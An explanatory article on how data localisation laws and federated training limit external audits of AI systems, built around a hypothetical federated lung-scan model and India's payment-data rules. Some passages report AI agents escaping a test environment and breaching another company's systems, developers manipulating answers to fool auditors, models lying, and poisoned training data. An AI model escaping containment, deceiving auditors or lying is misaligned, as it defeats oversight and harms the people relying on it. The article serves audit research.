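# How data localisation and federated training affect external auditing of AI systems

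## What auditors need, and what localisation and federated training are

An external audit of an AI system is an examination by someone outside the organisation that built or runs it, such as a regulator, a contracted auditor or an independent researcher. Auditors often need data as well as the model, and both data localisation and federated training can prevent them from getting those data. Data localisation laws require organisations to store or process certain data inside a country. Federated training builds one model from data held by many separate parties, who share changes to the model but not their records.

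In a hypothetical case, three hospitals in different countries train a model that reads chest scans and flags likely lung cancers. Hospital A contributes 6,000 scans, Hospital B 3,000 and Hospital C 1,000. A company sells the model to clinics in a fourth country, where it misses tumours in a group of patients, most of whom were scanned on older machines. The health regulator there wants to know why. Perhaps staff at Hospital C, the only one of the three with old scanners, mislabelled some images. Perhaps the old scanners in the fourth country produce images unlike any that the hospitals hold. Or the company may have raised the threshold for a flag in a software update, in which case the training data are not the cause. The clinics cannot tell these causes apart, because in each case they see only that the model failed to flag a tumour.

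### The three tasks of an external audit

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an empirical study that compares a system's performance with what people expect of it, as part of a wider process of accountability. It distinguishes second-party auditors, who work under contract to the developer, from third-party auditors, who do not. The health regulator is a third party and starts with little more than the clinics' complaints.

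The regulator's inquiry involves three tasks. It can test the model's behaviour by running scans through it and comparing the answers with confirmed diagnoses. It can reproduce an evaluation by repeating a test that the company reported and checking whether the result is the same. And it can trace the failure by working out what caused the model to miss the tumours. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of access that an auditor might want, from query interfaces and test datasets to system logs, board minutes and interviews with staff. The paper focuses on the largest AI developers, but most of its list applies to a hospital model too. How much of this access the regulator needs depends on the task.

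Testing a model's behaviour requires the least access, because the regulator only has to submit scans and see the answers. This is black-box access, meaning the auditor sees inputs and outputs but not the model's internal workings. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have to rely on it, while a developer's own staff may see everything. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least this much, because a query produces evidence about the actual model in use. Training data cannot provide that evidence, since a developer can produce many different models from the same records, depending on the architecture, the settings and the starting parameters, and these models may differ widely in accuracy or fairness.

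Besides being able to query the model, the regulator needs scans with known diagnoses, including enough from the affected group of patients. It also needs to run enough of these scans through the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that query rate limits can prevent evaluators from reaching statistically significant results.

Reproducing an evaluation is more demanding because it requires the same model version, test scans, threshold for a flag and scoring rule. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that a provider may silently update or retire a model between an incident and the investigation. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an observed output to the exact version and configuration that produced it.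 If the company's published accuracy came from scans at Hospital B, and the regulator cannot obtain those scans, it can still test the model on others. But a lower score could mean either that the company overstated its result or that the patients were different.

Tracing a failure can require almost anything on the list. Logs would show whether the threshold changed. The labelling history at Hospital C would show whether its staff made mistakes, though asking the person who did the labelling might be faster than checking any document. The regulator may also want white-box access, which would let it inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations they produce as the model processes a scan. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only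 query a system cannot study its parts separately. Such an auditor could not tell, for example, whether a wrong answer came from the model or from a filter the developer placed after it.

Casper and colleagues and Cen and Alur disagree less than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. Cen and Alur present black-box access as a minimum and accept that it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or practices. Their example of a problem that came from a developer's practices is Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, its ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". This change amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. Auditors examining the training procedure might have raised the question earlier.

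Dehghantanha and Homayoun count the training data as part of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues put data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The narrower definition is more helpful here because a model's weights and its training records can be kept in different places. The company could send the regulator a full copy of the lung model while the scans stay in the three hospitals. Under that definition, the regulator would have complete white-box access without being able to open any of the training records.

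Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence about an AI system by how quickly it disappears. Data in a processor's working memory may vanish within one request, logs last if someone kept them, and weights and training data last longest. The durable evidence often reveals the most about the origin of a fault, but the developer usually holds it, and the people who first noticed the harm cannot get it. In their hypothetical example, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The regulator, who has only outputs, can show that the harm is systematic but cannot tell whether it came from the model or from what users entered. Nobody has yet tested the scheme on a body of real investigations.

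Auditors also face tight limits without localisation or federated training. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Any claim that data location obstructs audits has to be compared with this baseline, where the developer already decides much of what an outsider sees.

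### What localisation laws require

*The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023) is a paper written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It defines data localisation as an explicit requirement to store or process data within a country's territory, and sorts such measures into three groups.

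The mildest form of localisation is a storage-only rule (Category 1 in the OECD's numbering), often known as mirroring. The organisation must keep the data in the country but may also store and process them elsewhere. Section 388 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, for example, lets a company hold its accounting records abroad as long as a copy remains in the UK. Governments usually adopt such rules to avoid jurisdictional problems for their own regulators, and Del Giovane and colleagues compare some of them to older rules that gave auditors physical access to a firm's books. So this form of localisation exists partly to help auditors, at least those of the home country.

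Storage with conditional transfer (Category 2) requires data to be kept in the country but allows them to leave under conditions set by law. One example is Australia's My Health Records Act 2012, which the Federal Register of Legislation lists as in force, in a version dated 1 July 2026. Section 77 is headed ["Requirement not to hold or take records outside Australia"](). The Act governs the national system of electronic health records, so it does not cover every scan in Australian hospitals. Patients and their registered healthcare providers can use the records while overseas, and the system's operator may take records abroad if they contain no personal or identifying information. None of the conditions that Del Giovane and colleagues describe would allow a foreign regulator to obtain identifiable records.

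The strictest group (Category 3) requires local storage and processing, and either bans transfer or allows it only with case-by-case permission. Del Giovane and colleagues place China's Cybersecurity Law in this group. The law took effect in 2017 and requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store "important data" in China. The placement involves some judgement, since an operator can send the data out if it applies for a security assessment and passes. They chose the stricter label because the law defines its terms so broadly that an operator may struggle to know what it covers. Measures that the Chinese internet regulator brought into force in September 2022 also treat access from abroad as an outbound transfer, so an auditor abroad who only viewed covered data on a screen would be exporting it.

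By early 2023, Del Giovane and colleagues had counted 96 localisation measures in 40 countries, more than two-thirds of them in the strictest group. Health data tended to face stricter rules. A few governments have switched from regulating where data is stored to regulating access to it. Until 2015, Denmark required companies to store their accounts in the country, with some exceptions. Since then, a company may keep them anywhere, as long as it can produce them for the Danish authorities at any time.

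For the lung model, suppose each hospital's country has a different one of these rules, and each rule covers scans. Hospital A must keep its 6,000 scans in its country, but the localisation law does not stop it from giving the regulator a copy. Hospital B can send its 3,000 scans once it has removed the identifying details. Hospital C cannot send its 1,000 scans, which are the ones from old machines, without its government's permission.

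Privacy laws can produce much the same result without any rule on storage. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require personal data to stay in the EU, but it allows transfers out only if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, the exporter has put safeguards in place such as standard contract terms, or one of a few narrow exceptions applies. The OECD's *Data localisation trends and challenges* says such conditions do not necessarily amount to localisation, though it accepts that a complete ban on transfer is a storage requirement in practice. Some researchers do count the conditions as localisation, on the grounds that they lead organisations to keep more data at home. The difference between conditions and a ban matters for audits because the remedies differ. A hospital and a foreign regulator may be able to satisfy the GDPR's conditions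 by agreeing on safeguards, whereas under an export ban they need an official permit or a change in the law.

### How federated training works

Federated training was developed to solve an engineering and privacy problem. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), all at Google, wanted to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones. Because such data are private and bulky, they preferred not to collect them in a data centre. Their argument in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* did not involve national storage laws.

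Training proceeds in rounds. In the lung case, a central party called the aggregator sends the current model to the three hospitals, which are the federation's sites. Each hospital trains the model further on its own scans and sends back the result. The aggregator combines the three results into a new shared model, and the next round begins. *SoK* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to verify federated training, notes that a site may return either its whole retrained model or only the update, meaning the difference from the model it received. The update often takes less bandwidth.

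The standard way to combine the results is federated averaging, in which larger sites count for more:

**w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) × w_k**

Here w_k is the model from site k, n_k is the number of training examples at that site, and n is the total across all sites. The aggregator applies the rule to every parameter in the model. For one parameter, with made-up values, the calculation looks like this:

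| Site | Scans (n_k) | Weight (n_k / n) | Value after local training | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Hospital B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Hospital C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Shared model | 10,000 | 1.0 | | **0.74** |

Taking the weighted average of the updates instead of the values gives the same result. If the parameter stood at 0.60 before the round, the three hospitals changed it by −0.10, +0.20 and +1.40. The weighted sum of those changes is 0.14, which again brings the shared value to 0.74. A plain average of the three local values would have been 1.10, so weighting by size pulls the shared value much closer to Hospital A's. This weighting could have caused the missed tumours even if nobody mislabelled anything, because nine-tenths of the weight in every round came from hospitals with no old scanners.

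The weights are chosen so that every scan counts equally. If each hospital takes one training step per round, using all its scans, the weighted average exactly matches the step a single computer would have taken on the pooled 10,000 scans. In practice, the sites take many steps between rounds to reduce communication, so the match is no longer exact. With five passes over the data in batches of 50, Hospital A would take 600 steps per round and Hospital C would take 100.

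McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging separately trained models works, using two models trained on different sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average performed badly when the models started from different random parameters, but it did better on the full dataset than either model alone when both started from the same parameters. This is why every site starts each round from the shared model. Anyone rerunning the training would therefore need the starting parameters, the number of local passes, the batch size and the learning rate, as well as the scans.

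The regulator would learn more from the three separate contributions than from the final 0.74, but the aggregator may never have had access to them. Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only their sum.

### Hospitals and phones

The lung model comes from a federation of institutions, which the technical literature calls "cross-silo", while a federation of devices is called "cross-device". *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical institutional federation at 2 to 100 participants and device federations at up to ten billion. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives the same range for institutions and puts device federations at potentially millions of devices. Google has used federated training for its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple has used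 it for its own keyboard and for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri".

The difference in scale affects what an auditor can do. Each hospital is identifiable, takes part in many rounds, and has staff who can answer questions. In a device federation, Avent and colleagues write, the server typically picks between 50 and 5,000 phones for a round and can expect at least 5% of them to drop out. A phone will probably contribute to a given model only once, and the system cannot contact a specific phone directly. An auditor could ask Hospital C about its labels, but would have no practical way to find the phone that sent a strange contribution in round 400.

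### Each can occur without the other

Neither localisation nor federated training requires the other, though people often mention them together because federated training can use records that cannot leave a country. A company in a country with an export ban can collect scans from every hospital there and train a model in one domestic data centre, without federated training. The home regulator would then find all the records in one building, but a foreign regulator could not take any of them out of the country. Conversely, two hospitals in the same city may choose federated training because neither wants to give its patients' records to the other. Their regulator would not have to deal with a border, but the evidence would still be split between two archives and an aggregator.

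Federated training can still send sensitive information across a border. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple language model that represents a text by the words it contains. The update a phone sends when training such a model can reveal exactly which words its owner typed. Whether a localisation law covers that update depends on how the law defines the data it protects.

The two obstacles also call for different remedies. With a permit from Hospital C's government, the foreign regulator could gain access to the hospital's archive. But a permit could not recover the hospital's individual updates if the aggregator had deleted them after each round. McMahan and colleagues recommended keeping updates only briefly because they saw no reason to store them once the aggregator had applied them.

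## The four main views of how data location affects audits

Two of the four main views concern localisation laws. Some central banks and governments believe keeping records in the country strengthens supervision, while advocates of free data flows believe it splits oversight, so no authority sees the whole system. The other two views concern federated training. Some researchers argue that it removes evidence auditors would otherwise use. Others see it as a way to test models on data that nobody would have released to an auditor.

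### Local storage strengthens supervision

*Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), an order from India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, makes the case for local storage. Sent to banks and payment companies on 6 April, it notes that digital payments had grown considerably and that some companies did not store their payment data in India. For better monitoring, the bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the data, including data held by the companies' contractors and other intermediaries.

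The order required companies to store all their payment data "in a system only in India". The data had to cover each transaction from end to end, though companies could also keep data on the foreign leg of a cross-border payment abroad. Companies had six months to comply and had to report to the bank by 15 October 2018. They also had to submit a board-approved System Audit Report by the end of that year. An auditor approved by CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, had to certify in the report that the company had moved its data.

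Without a rule requiring local storage, a supervisor may need records from a server in another country, where a court or government can stop the company from handing them over. *Data localisation and the danger of a 'splinternet'* (Kesari, 2018) reports that Indian security agencies have long been frustrated by the "glacial pace" of requests under international treaties. Local storage would let an Indian authority deal with a company and a server that are both within its reach.

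The same records would matter in an audit of an AI system. Suppose the RBI wanted to know whether a card company's fraud-detection model wrongly blocked payments from one group of customers. It would need records of many blocked and approved payments, which under the order should all be in India. But the System Audit Report would not show whether the model had done this. According to the RBI's FAQ on *Storage of Payment System Data*, the report should cover matters such as data storage, database maintenance, backups and security. An auditor could check all of these without testing any of the company's models.

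The big card companies opposed the order. NDTV's *RBI said to be sticking with plan to force payments firms*, a Reuters story from October 2018, reports that Mastercard, Visa and American Express had met Indian policymakers, including the finance minister, to ask for more time. They also asked repeatedly for permission to keep one copy of the data in India and another abroad, known as mirroring. Government sources had told Reuters that strict localisation was essential for easier access to data during investigations. At a meeting in Mumbai that month, RBI officials refused to give more time and, according to one industry source, "specifically said no mirroring."

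The Wire's *RBI firm on data localisation* reports that India's finance ministry had also suggested mirroring. Of the 80 payment providers covered, 64 said they were ready to store data locally, including Google, Amazon and WhatsApp. The other 16, including the major card companies, asked for more time, and the RBI told them to rent space on an Indian cloud service while they built their own systems.

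In July 2018, Kesari asked why a copy in India would not be enough. An October editorial in Business Standard called the aim of supervisory access "unobjectionable" but argued that mirroring would achieve it. The editorial assumed that companies would also have to process payments in India, but the RBI's June 2019 FAQ allowed processing abroad if the company brought the data back to India and deleted the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first.

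This concession makes the RBI's refusal to allow mirroring harder to explain by supervision alone. With or without mirroring, data can leave India for processing and the RBI has a full set of records at home. Deleting the foreign copy adds no records to that set, though it might improve their quality, because a company that must use its Indian records for refunds and disputes has more reason to keep them complete than one that stores them only for the regulator. Deletion also makes the data harder for other governments to obtain. One payments executive told The Wire that the regulator "does not want other countries to store Indian data".

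Under the FAQ, a company may share payment data with an overseas regulator, depending on the nature or origin of the transaction, but only with the RBI's approval. The order therefore gives the RBI access to the records and a say in which overseas regulators can see them.

The RBI enforced the rule by barring American Express and Diners Club from taking on new domestic customers from 1 May 2021, and Mastercard from 22 July, according to *Failure of Credit Card Companies to Comply RBI's Directive* (2021), the Indian Ministry of Finance's answer to a question in parliament. Each ban would last until the company complied in full and submitted a satisfactory audit report. The RBI lifted Mastercard's ban on 16 June 2022 and American Express's on 24 August. It has also lifted the ban on Diners Club.

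The bank has since applied the same design to lending apps, which must keep customer data on Indian servers and delete any foreign copy within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Reserve Bank of India Digital Lending Directions 2025*. India's general data protection law permits transfers abroad but leaves stricter sector rules in force, as the International Trade Administration's *India Country Commercial Guide* explains. Other governments defend local storage for reasons beyond supervision. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), from South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, lists privacy, national security, taxation and competition in AI among the reasons governments regulate where data go.

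If local storage strengthens supervision, the RBI should now be getting records it could not get before, or getting them sooner, and using them to find faults. Storing data only locally should also produce better results than mirroring, unless the RBI had some other reason for refusing to allow mirroring. The bans show that the RBI can make companies move their data, but not that it has supervised them any better since.

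### Local storage splits oversight

The most direct reply to the RBI comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that campaigns for free data flows. Its report *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost* (Cory and Dascoli, 2021) counted 144 localisation measures in 62 countries. This is more than the OECD later counted, at least partly because the report includes rules that make transfers so difficult that companies keep data in the country anyway.

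Cory and Dascoli argue that a company's duties do not depend on where it keeps its servers. A payment company needs a licence to operate in India, so the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) can demand its records wherever they are. The RBI's bans support this argument, since a regulator that can stop Mastercard from taking new customers until it moves its data could presumably threaten the same ban to obtain records held abroad.

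They also doubt that access to local data is ever "unfettered". If a company encrypts what it stores, the regulator still has to request the data in readable form through the relevant legal procedure. According to Cory and Dascoli, policymakers in India, China and Turkey "routinely fail to provide evidence" that they had faced a genuine cross-border problem in financial oversight.

Cory and Dascoli also argue that if every country required data to be stored locally, each authority would have the records from its own territory but would need help from all the others to see the rest. They cite an EU report which found that 55% of criminal investigations require electronic evidence from another country. They prefer rules that guarantee regulators access to data and let companies choose where to store it.

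Yayboke and Sheppard, in *The Real National Security Concerns over Data Localization*, apply similar reasoning to police and intelligence agencies. Their brief followed a May 2021 workshop at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another American think tank. Countries usually obtain evidence from each other under mutual legal assistance treaties, many of which predate widespread internet use. The US Department of Justice estimated in 2015 that requests from foreign authorities had risen by 60% in a decade. Yayboke and Sheppard expect stricter localisation to strain this system further and to shelter people who run illicit finance or disinformation on platforms whose data cannot leave the country. They accept that law enforcement agencies have legitimate reasons to want access to data and to keep it from hostile actors.

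Some financial regulators agree that localisation can work against them. The *United States – Singapore Joint Statement on Financial Services Data Connectivity* (2020), from the U.S. Treasury and Singapore's central bank, warns that it can "inhibit financial regulatory and supervisory access to information". It adds that moving data freely makes cross-border money laundering easier to detect. An auditor of a global fraud-detection model would have the same difficulty. If criminals sent money from India through two other countries, each country's records might look harmless, and the auditor would need all three sets to see what the model had missed.

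ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM, three European groups of academies, made a related complaint about health data in *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), where they wrote that reduced global sharing "is hurting everyone". According to ALLEA's summary of the report, EU law left no workable way to send even pseudonymised records for public research to some institutions outside Europe, because the laws governing those institutions prevented them from signing the required contracts. An independent team that wanted to check a medical model on European patients' data could run into the same problem, although the academies were concerned with research and the EU's conditions on transfer are not strictly localisation.

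Much of the advocacy for free data flows comes from companies that profit from them. Mastercard's website hosts the International Center for Law & Economics' *Data flows payments and insurance*, which cites an estimate that stricter localisation would cut imports of digital services by 31%. BSA's *Global Data Alliance Welcomes US and Singapore Commitment to Cross-Border Financial Data* expresses the software industry's support for the joint statement. During the dispute in India, American companies asked the US Treasury to help weaken the RBI's order. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Must Choose Between Big Tech and U.S. Sovereignty* argues that technology interests have spent a decade seeking trade agreements that limit governments' power over data.

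CSIS's recent article *Reinforce, Don't Reopen* defends the ban on forced localisation in the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and argues that the value of the data flowing between the three countries "accrues overwhelmingly to U.S. firms". ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* supports keeping both that ban and the agreement's protection of source code from forced disclosure. The source code protection could also limit what an auditor sees. Some companies had an interest in localisation too. Paytm, a large Indian payment company that already stored its data in India, supported the RBI's localisation rules, according to BloombergQuint's *No Signs Of A Thaw Between RBI And Payment Firms*.

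These interests are a good reason to ask for actual cases, though they don't make the argument about oversight wrong. If local storage splits oversight, there should be investigations in which a localisation law delayed or prevented the release of records to a foreign regulator, and faults that became visible only when someone combined records from several countries. The US government's current objection concerns companies more than regulators. In its 2026 report on trade barriers, the US Trade Representative says that the RBI's storage rule makes it harder for companies to detect fraud and secure global networks, according to Rediff's *US raises concerns over India's data protection, internet shutdown policies* (2026). India and the US were still discussing data localisation in trade talks in June, according to The Week's *The last mile home* (2026).

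### How local storage can do both

American financial regulators have supported both positions at different times. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade agreement, would have banned forced localisation in most sectors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TPP Financial Services Data Flows*, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted during the talks to exclude financial services from the ban. They had been unable to get data they needed during the 2008–09 financial crisis, and they wanted to keep the option of requiring local storage.

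ITIF's *Financial Data Does Not Need or Deserve Special Treatment in Trade Agreements* (2016) replied that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, had already dealt with the data access problems that arose when the bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. It also pointed out that the agreement let regulators override its rules to protect the financial system. Still, the crisis shows a weakness in the argument that a licence is enough, because the threat to restrict new business that works on Mastercard has little effect on a bank that has already collapsed.

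In May 2016, after business groups and members of Congress objected, the Treasury proposed a compromise for future agreements. Under it, governments could not require local storage as long as their financial regulators could reach the data abroad, and a regulator would have to consult companies before imposing such a rule. The Treasury reportedly discussed the draft with JPMorgan, Citigroup and other financial companies. The non-binding 2020 statement with Singapore follows the same approach. It opposes localisation where regulators have "full and timely access", and gives companies a chance to fix any access problem before they have to move their data.

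The effect of a storage rule therefore depends partly on which regulator is asking. For Indian payment data, the main options compare as follows:

| Rule | The RBI | A foreign regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Storage anywhere, with a duty to produce records | Can demand records from companies it licenses, though foreign law or a bankruptcy may get in the way | Can demand records from companies under its own authority |
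| Mirroring | Can inspect a full copy in India | Can seek the copy held abroad |
| The 2018 order | Can inspect a full copy in India | Needs the RBI's approval; lasting copies abroad exist only for cross-border payments |

Moving from the top row to mirroring helps the RBI and does little harm to a foreign regulator. Moving from mirroring to the 2018 order harms the foreign regulator without giving the RBI any more records. Both views of localisation can therefore be true of the same law, and the strongest evidence for each would come from a different authority.

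In the lung-scan case, the regulator with access may also have no reason to use it. Hospital C's home regulator can inspect the 1,000 scans from old machines, but the missed tumours are in another country and nobody at home has complained. The regulator that received the complaints cannot inspect the scans unless Hospital C's government allows it. An audit would depend on one authority agreeing to investigate on behalf of another.

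### Federated training removes evidence

When a company trains a model on pooled records, an auditor with enough authority can ask to see them. Federated training leaves the records at each hospital, and secure aggregation may hide each hospital's model updates even from the server that combines them.

In *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, Oh and Bui (2026) argue that this makes certain faults hard to detect. They study large general-purpose models. Each site adapts the model to its own data by training a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and the aggregator averages only the adapters. They define a "silent failure" as a decline in the model's behaviour that does not trigger the usual performance alarms. They describe six kinds, including growing bias between demographic groups, overconfidence in wrong answers, and the gradual loss of safety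 training.

One of the six, "fairness collapse", occurs when federated training makes the model's performance much more uneven across sites. Oh and Bui measure the unevenness with a standard deviation:

**Disp(F) = std(M(F, P_1), …, M(F, P_K))**

Here F is the model, P_k is the data at site k, K is the number of sites, and M is a measure of performance such as accuracy. They identify a collapse when Disp is far higher for the combined model than for the one the sites started with, beyond what legitimate differences between the sites would explain. Made-up accuracy figures for the three hospitals show how an auditor could miss this:

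| | Starting model | After federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 88% | 95% |
| Hospital B | 86% | 93% |
| Hospital C | 84% | 70% |
| All scans together | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Disp, in percentage points | 1.6 | 11.3 |

The overall score weights each hospital by its number of scans, so Hospital C counts for only a tenth of it. An auditor who saw only that score would conclude that training had improved the model by almost five points, and would not see that accuracy at Hospital C had fallen by 14 points.

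Other silent failures build up slowly. Oh and Bui describe "alignment erosion", in which local training slightly weakens the model's compliance with its safety rules and each round starts from the weakened version. If a compliance score between 0 and 1 dropped by 0.002 per round, probably nobody would notice a single drop, but after 100 rounds the score would have fallen by 0.2. The aggregator cannot calculate the score for each site's model because it has no access to the models' outputs.

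Oh and Bui support their argument with a review of twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks designed for federated training measure how well the system performs but reveal little about the model's behaviour, and the ones that test trustworthiness require access that a federation does not allow. The review makes a good case that auditors lack suitable tools, but it does not measure how often faults go undetected. Oh and Bui also acknowledge that evaluation is unreliable even when one organisation has all the data, for example because test questions leak into the training set.

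Researchers could test this view by planting the same fault, such as a batch of mislabelled scans, in a model trained on pooled records and in a federated one. If federation removes useful evidence, auditors should find the fault, or its source, less often in the federated model.

### Audits can travel to the data

In federated evaluation, an auditor sends the finished model to each site, which tests it on local data and returns only the scores. Researchers who develop the method see federation as an opportunity for auditors, because a hospital that would never release its scans may agree to run a test on them. Oh and Bui have some sympathy with this approach and end by calling for research on privacy-preserving ways to evaluate a model's behaviour.

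For the lung model, the regulator could send all three hospitals the same version of the model and instructions for scoring it. Each hospital would run it on scans with confirmed diagnoses and report the share of tumours the model found, perhaps separately for old and new scanners. With the made-up figures above, the regulator would receive 95%, 93% and 70% instead of a single 91.9%, and Hospital C's problem would be obvious. The scans would never leave the hospitals, though a strict government might still require permission to export the scores.

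The RBI's order uses a simple version of the same idea, without federated training. The approved auditor examines a company's systems and the RBI receives a report, so the payment records stay where they are. A foreign regulator might accept a similar report from an auditor it trusted, if the RBI agreed.

Local tests depend on the people and records at each site. If staff at Hospital C had labelled some tumours as healthy tissue, the model might have learned to repeat the mistake. A local test would then compare the model's answers with the same wrong labels and give it a high score. To find the error, an auditor would have to send someone to re-read the scans.

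This view uses a different baseline from the view that federated training removes evidence. Oh and Bui compare a federation with a single organisation that has all the data and can inspect them. Supporters of federated evaluation compare it with hospitals that refuse to share anything, so auditors had no pooled data to lose. If the supporters are right, auditors will reach hospitals that had turned down earlier requests for data, and the scores will match what an outside team finds when it gets permission to examine the same records directly.

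### The questions that divide the views

Six questions separate these positions, and evidence on any of them would strengthen some views and weaken others.

- How much data does an audit need? If an auditor can find most faults by querying the model with test cases of its own, it matters much less where the training records are.
- Do local tests suffice? Supporters of federated evaluation need the scores from each site to be honest and comparable, even when the sites label their data differently.
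- Can someone else repeat the results? A second team may be unable to enter the country or the hospital where the first one worked, and the records may have changed by the time it does.
- Can an auditor trace a failure to its cause? Low accuracy at Hospital C shows where to look, but finding out why may require old updates that the aggregator has deleted or never saw.
- Can proofs replace inspection? Cryptography or secure hardware might show that a hospital ran the right test on the right model without revealing any scans, though a proof of that kind would not establish that the diagnoses were correct.
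- Who can compel access? The RBI could threaten Mastercard's business in India, but a regulator in the country where the lung model failed may have no such power over a hospital abroad.

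## How much an audit of model behaviour depends on access to data

Experiments from November 2026 suggest that an auditor's needs depend on what the audit is meant to measure, and that two opposing positions on access are too general. The first is that the location of the training data should matter little if an auditor can find out how a model behaves by querying it. On this view, the regulator investigating the lung model could run its own scans through the model and count the tumours it missed, even if Hospital C never opened its archive. Hartmann and colleagues take the second position. They call access to the model and its training data "crucial" for external audits, and they criticise the EU's AI Act for not giving independent researchers a right to either.

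### Queries, internals and computing power

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together: access to the model, data, and computing power. For each audit task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job and recorded how well it did with each combination. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe.

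| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to judge | The size of the gap between two groups' average predictions | Whether the reported answer really belonged to the query | Whether a reply was a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | 1–1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 for each language model |
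| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access to internals | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated this quantity:

**Gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|**

More queries reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap being estimated is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who sees only outputs therefore has the right kind of information and mainly needs more of it.

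The number of queries can matter a lot. Suppose the lung model misses 10% of tumours on images from new scanners and 20% on images from old ones. If the regulator tests 50 confirmed tumours from each type of scanner, the standard error of the measured difference is about 7 percentage points, so a real gap of 10 points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 1,000 tumours from each, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Inspecting the model's weights would not make up for testing too few tumours.

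Manipulated answers gave the opposite result. To manipulate an answer, the developer returned the model's answer to a different input, chosen so that the yes-or-no answer flipped but the model seemed about as confident as before. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Probes that saw only final answers scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had.

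The raw score added 0.08 to the average AUROC, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer is next to the input and plausibly preserves information that later layers lose, while a bare "yes" contains no trace of the input that produced it. A developer would also find it harder to fake consistent activations across several layers than to flip an answer. Even with these gains, the average AUROC is only about 0.7, which is far from reliable, although the average includes probes trained on a single query per model.

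For detecting lies, most of the benefit of access to hidden layers came from the one closest to the output, which added 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor could substitute one resource for another, such as more queries when a company refuses to reveal a model's internals. In this task, more transcripts nearly made up for the lack of hidden layers. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer reached 0.98.

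These scores came from lies that are easy to detect, in which the model was instructed to deceive the user about simple true-or-false statements. When the researchers tried the probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something dangerous, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. Training on more transcripts often made the probes worse at detecting these other lies, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of one type.

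A real auditor would also struggle to build such probes. Each fairness probe was trained on 1,155 models whose true gaps the researchers already knew, but the regulator has one lung model and does not know its gap. The classifiers in the first two tasks were also tiny, with five input features. The experiments are better evidence about which resource matters for which task than about how many queries a regulator should demand.

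### Test cases are data too

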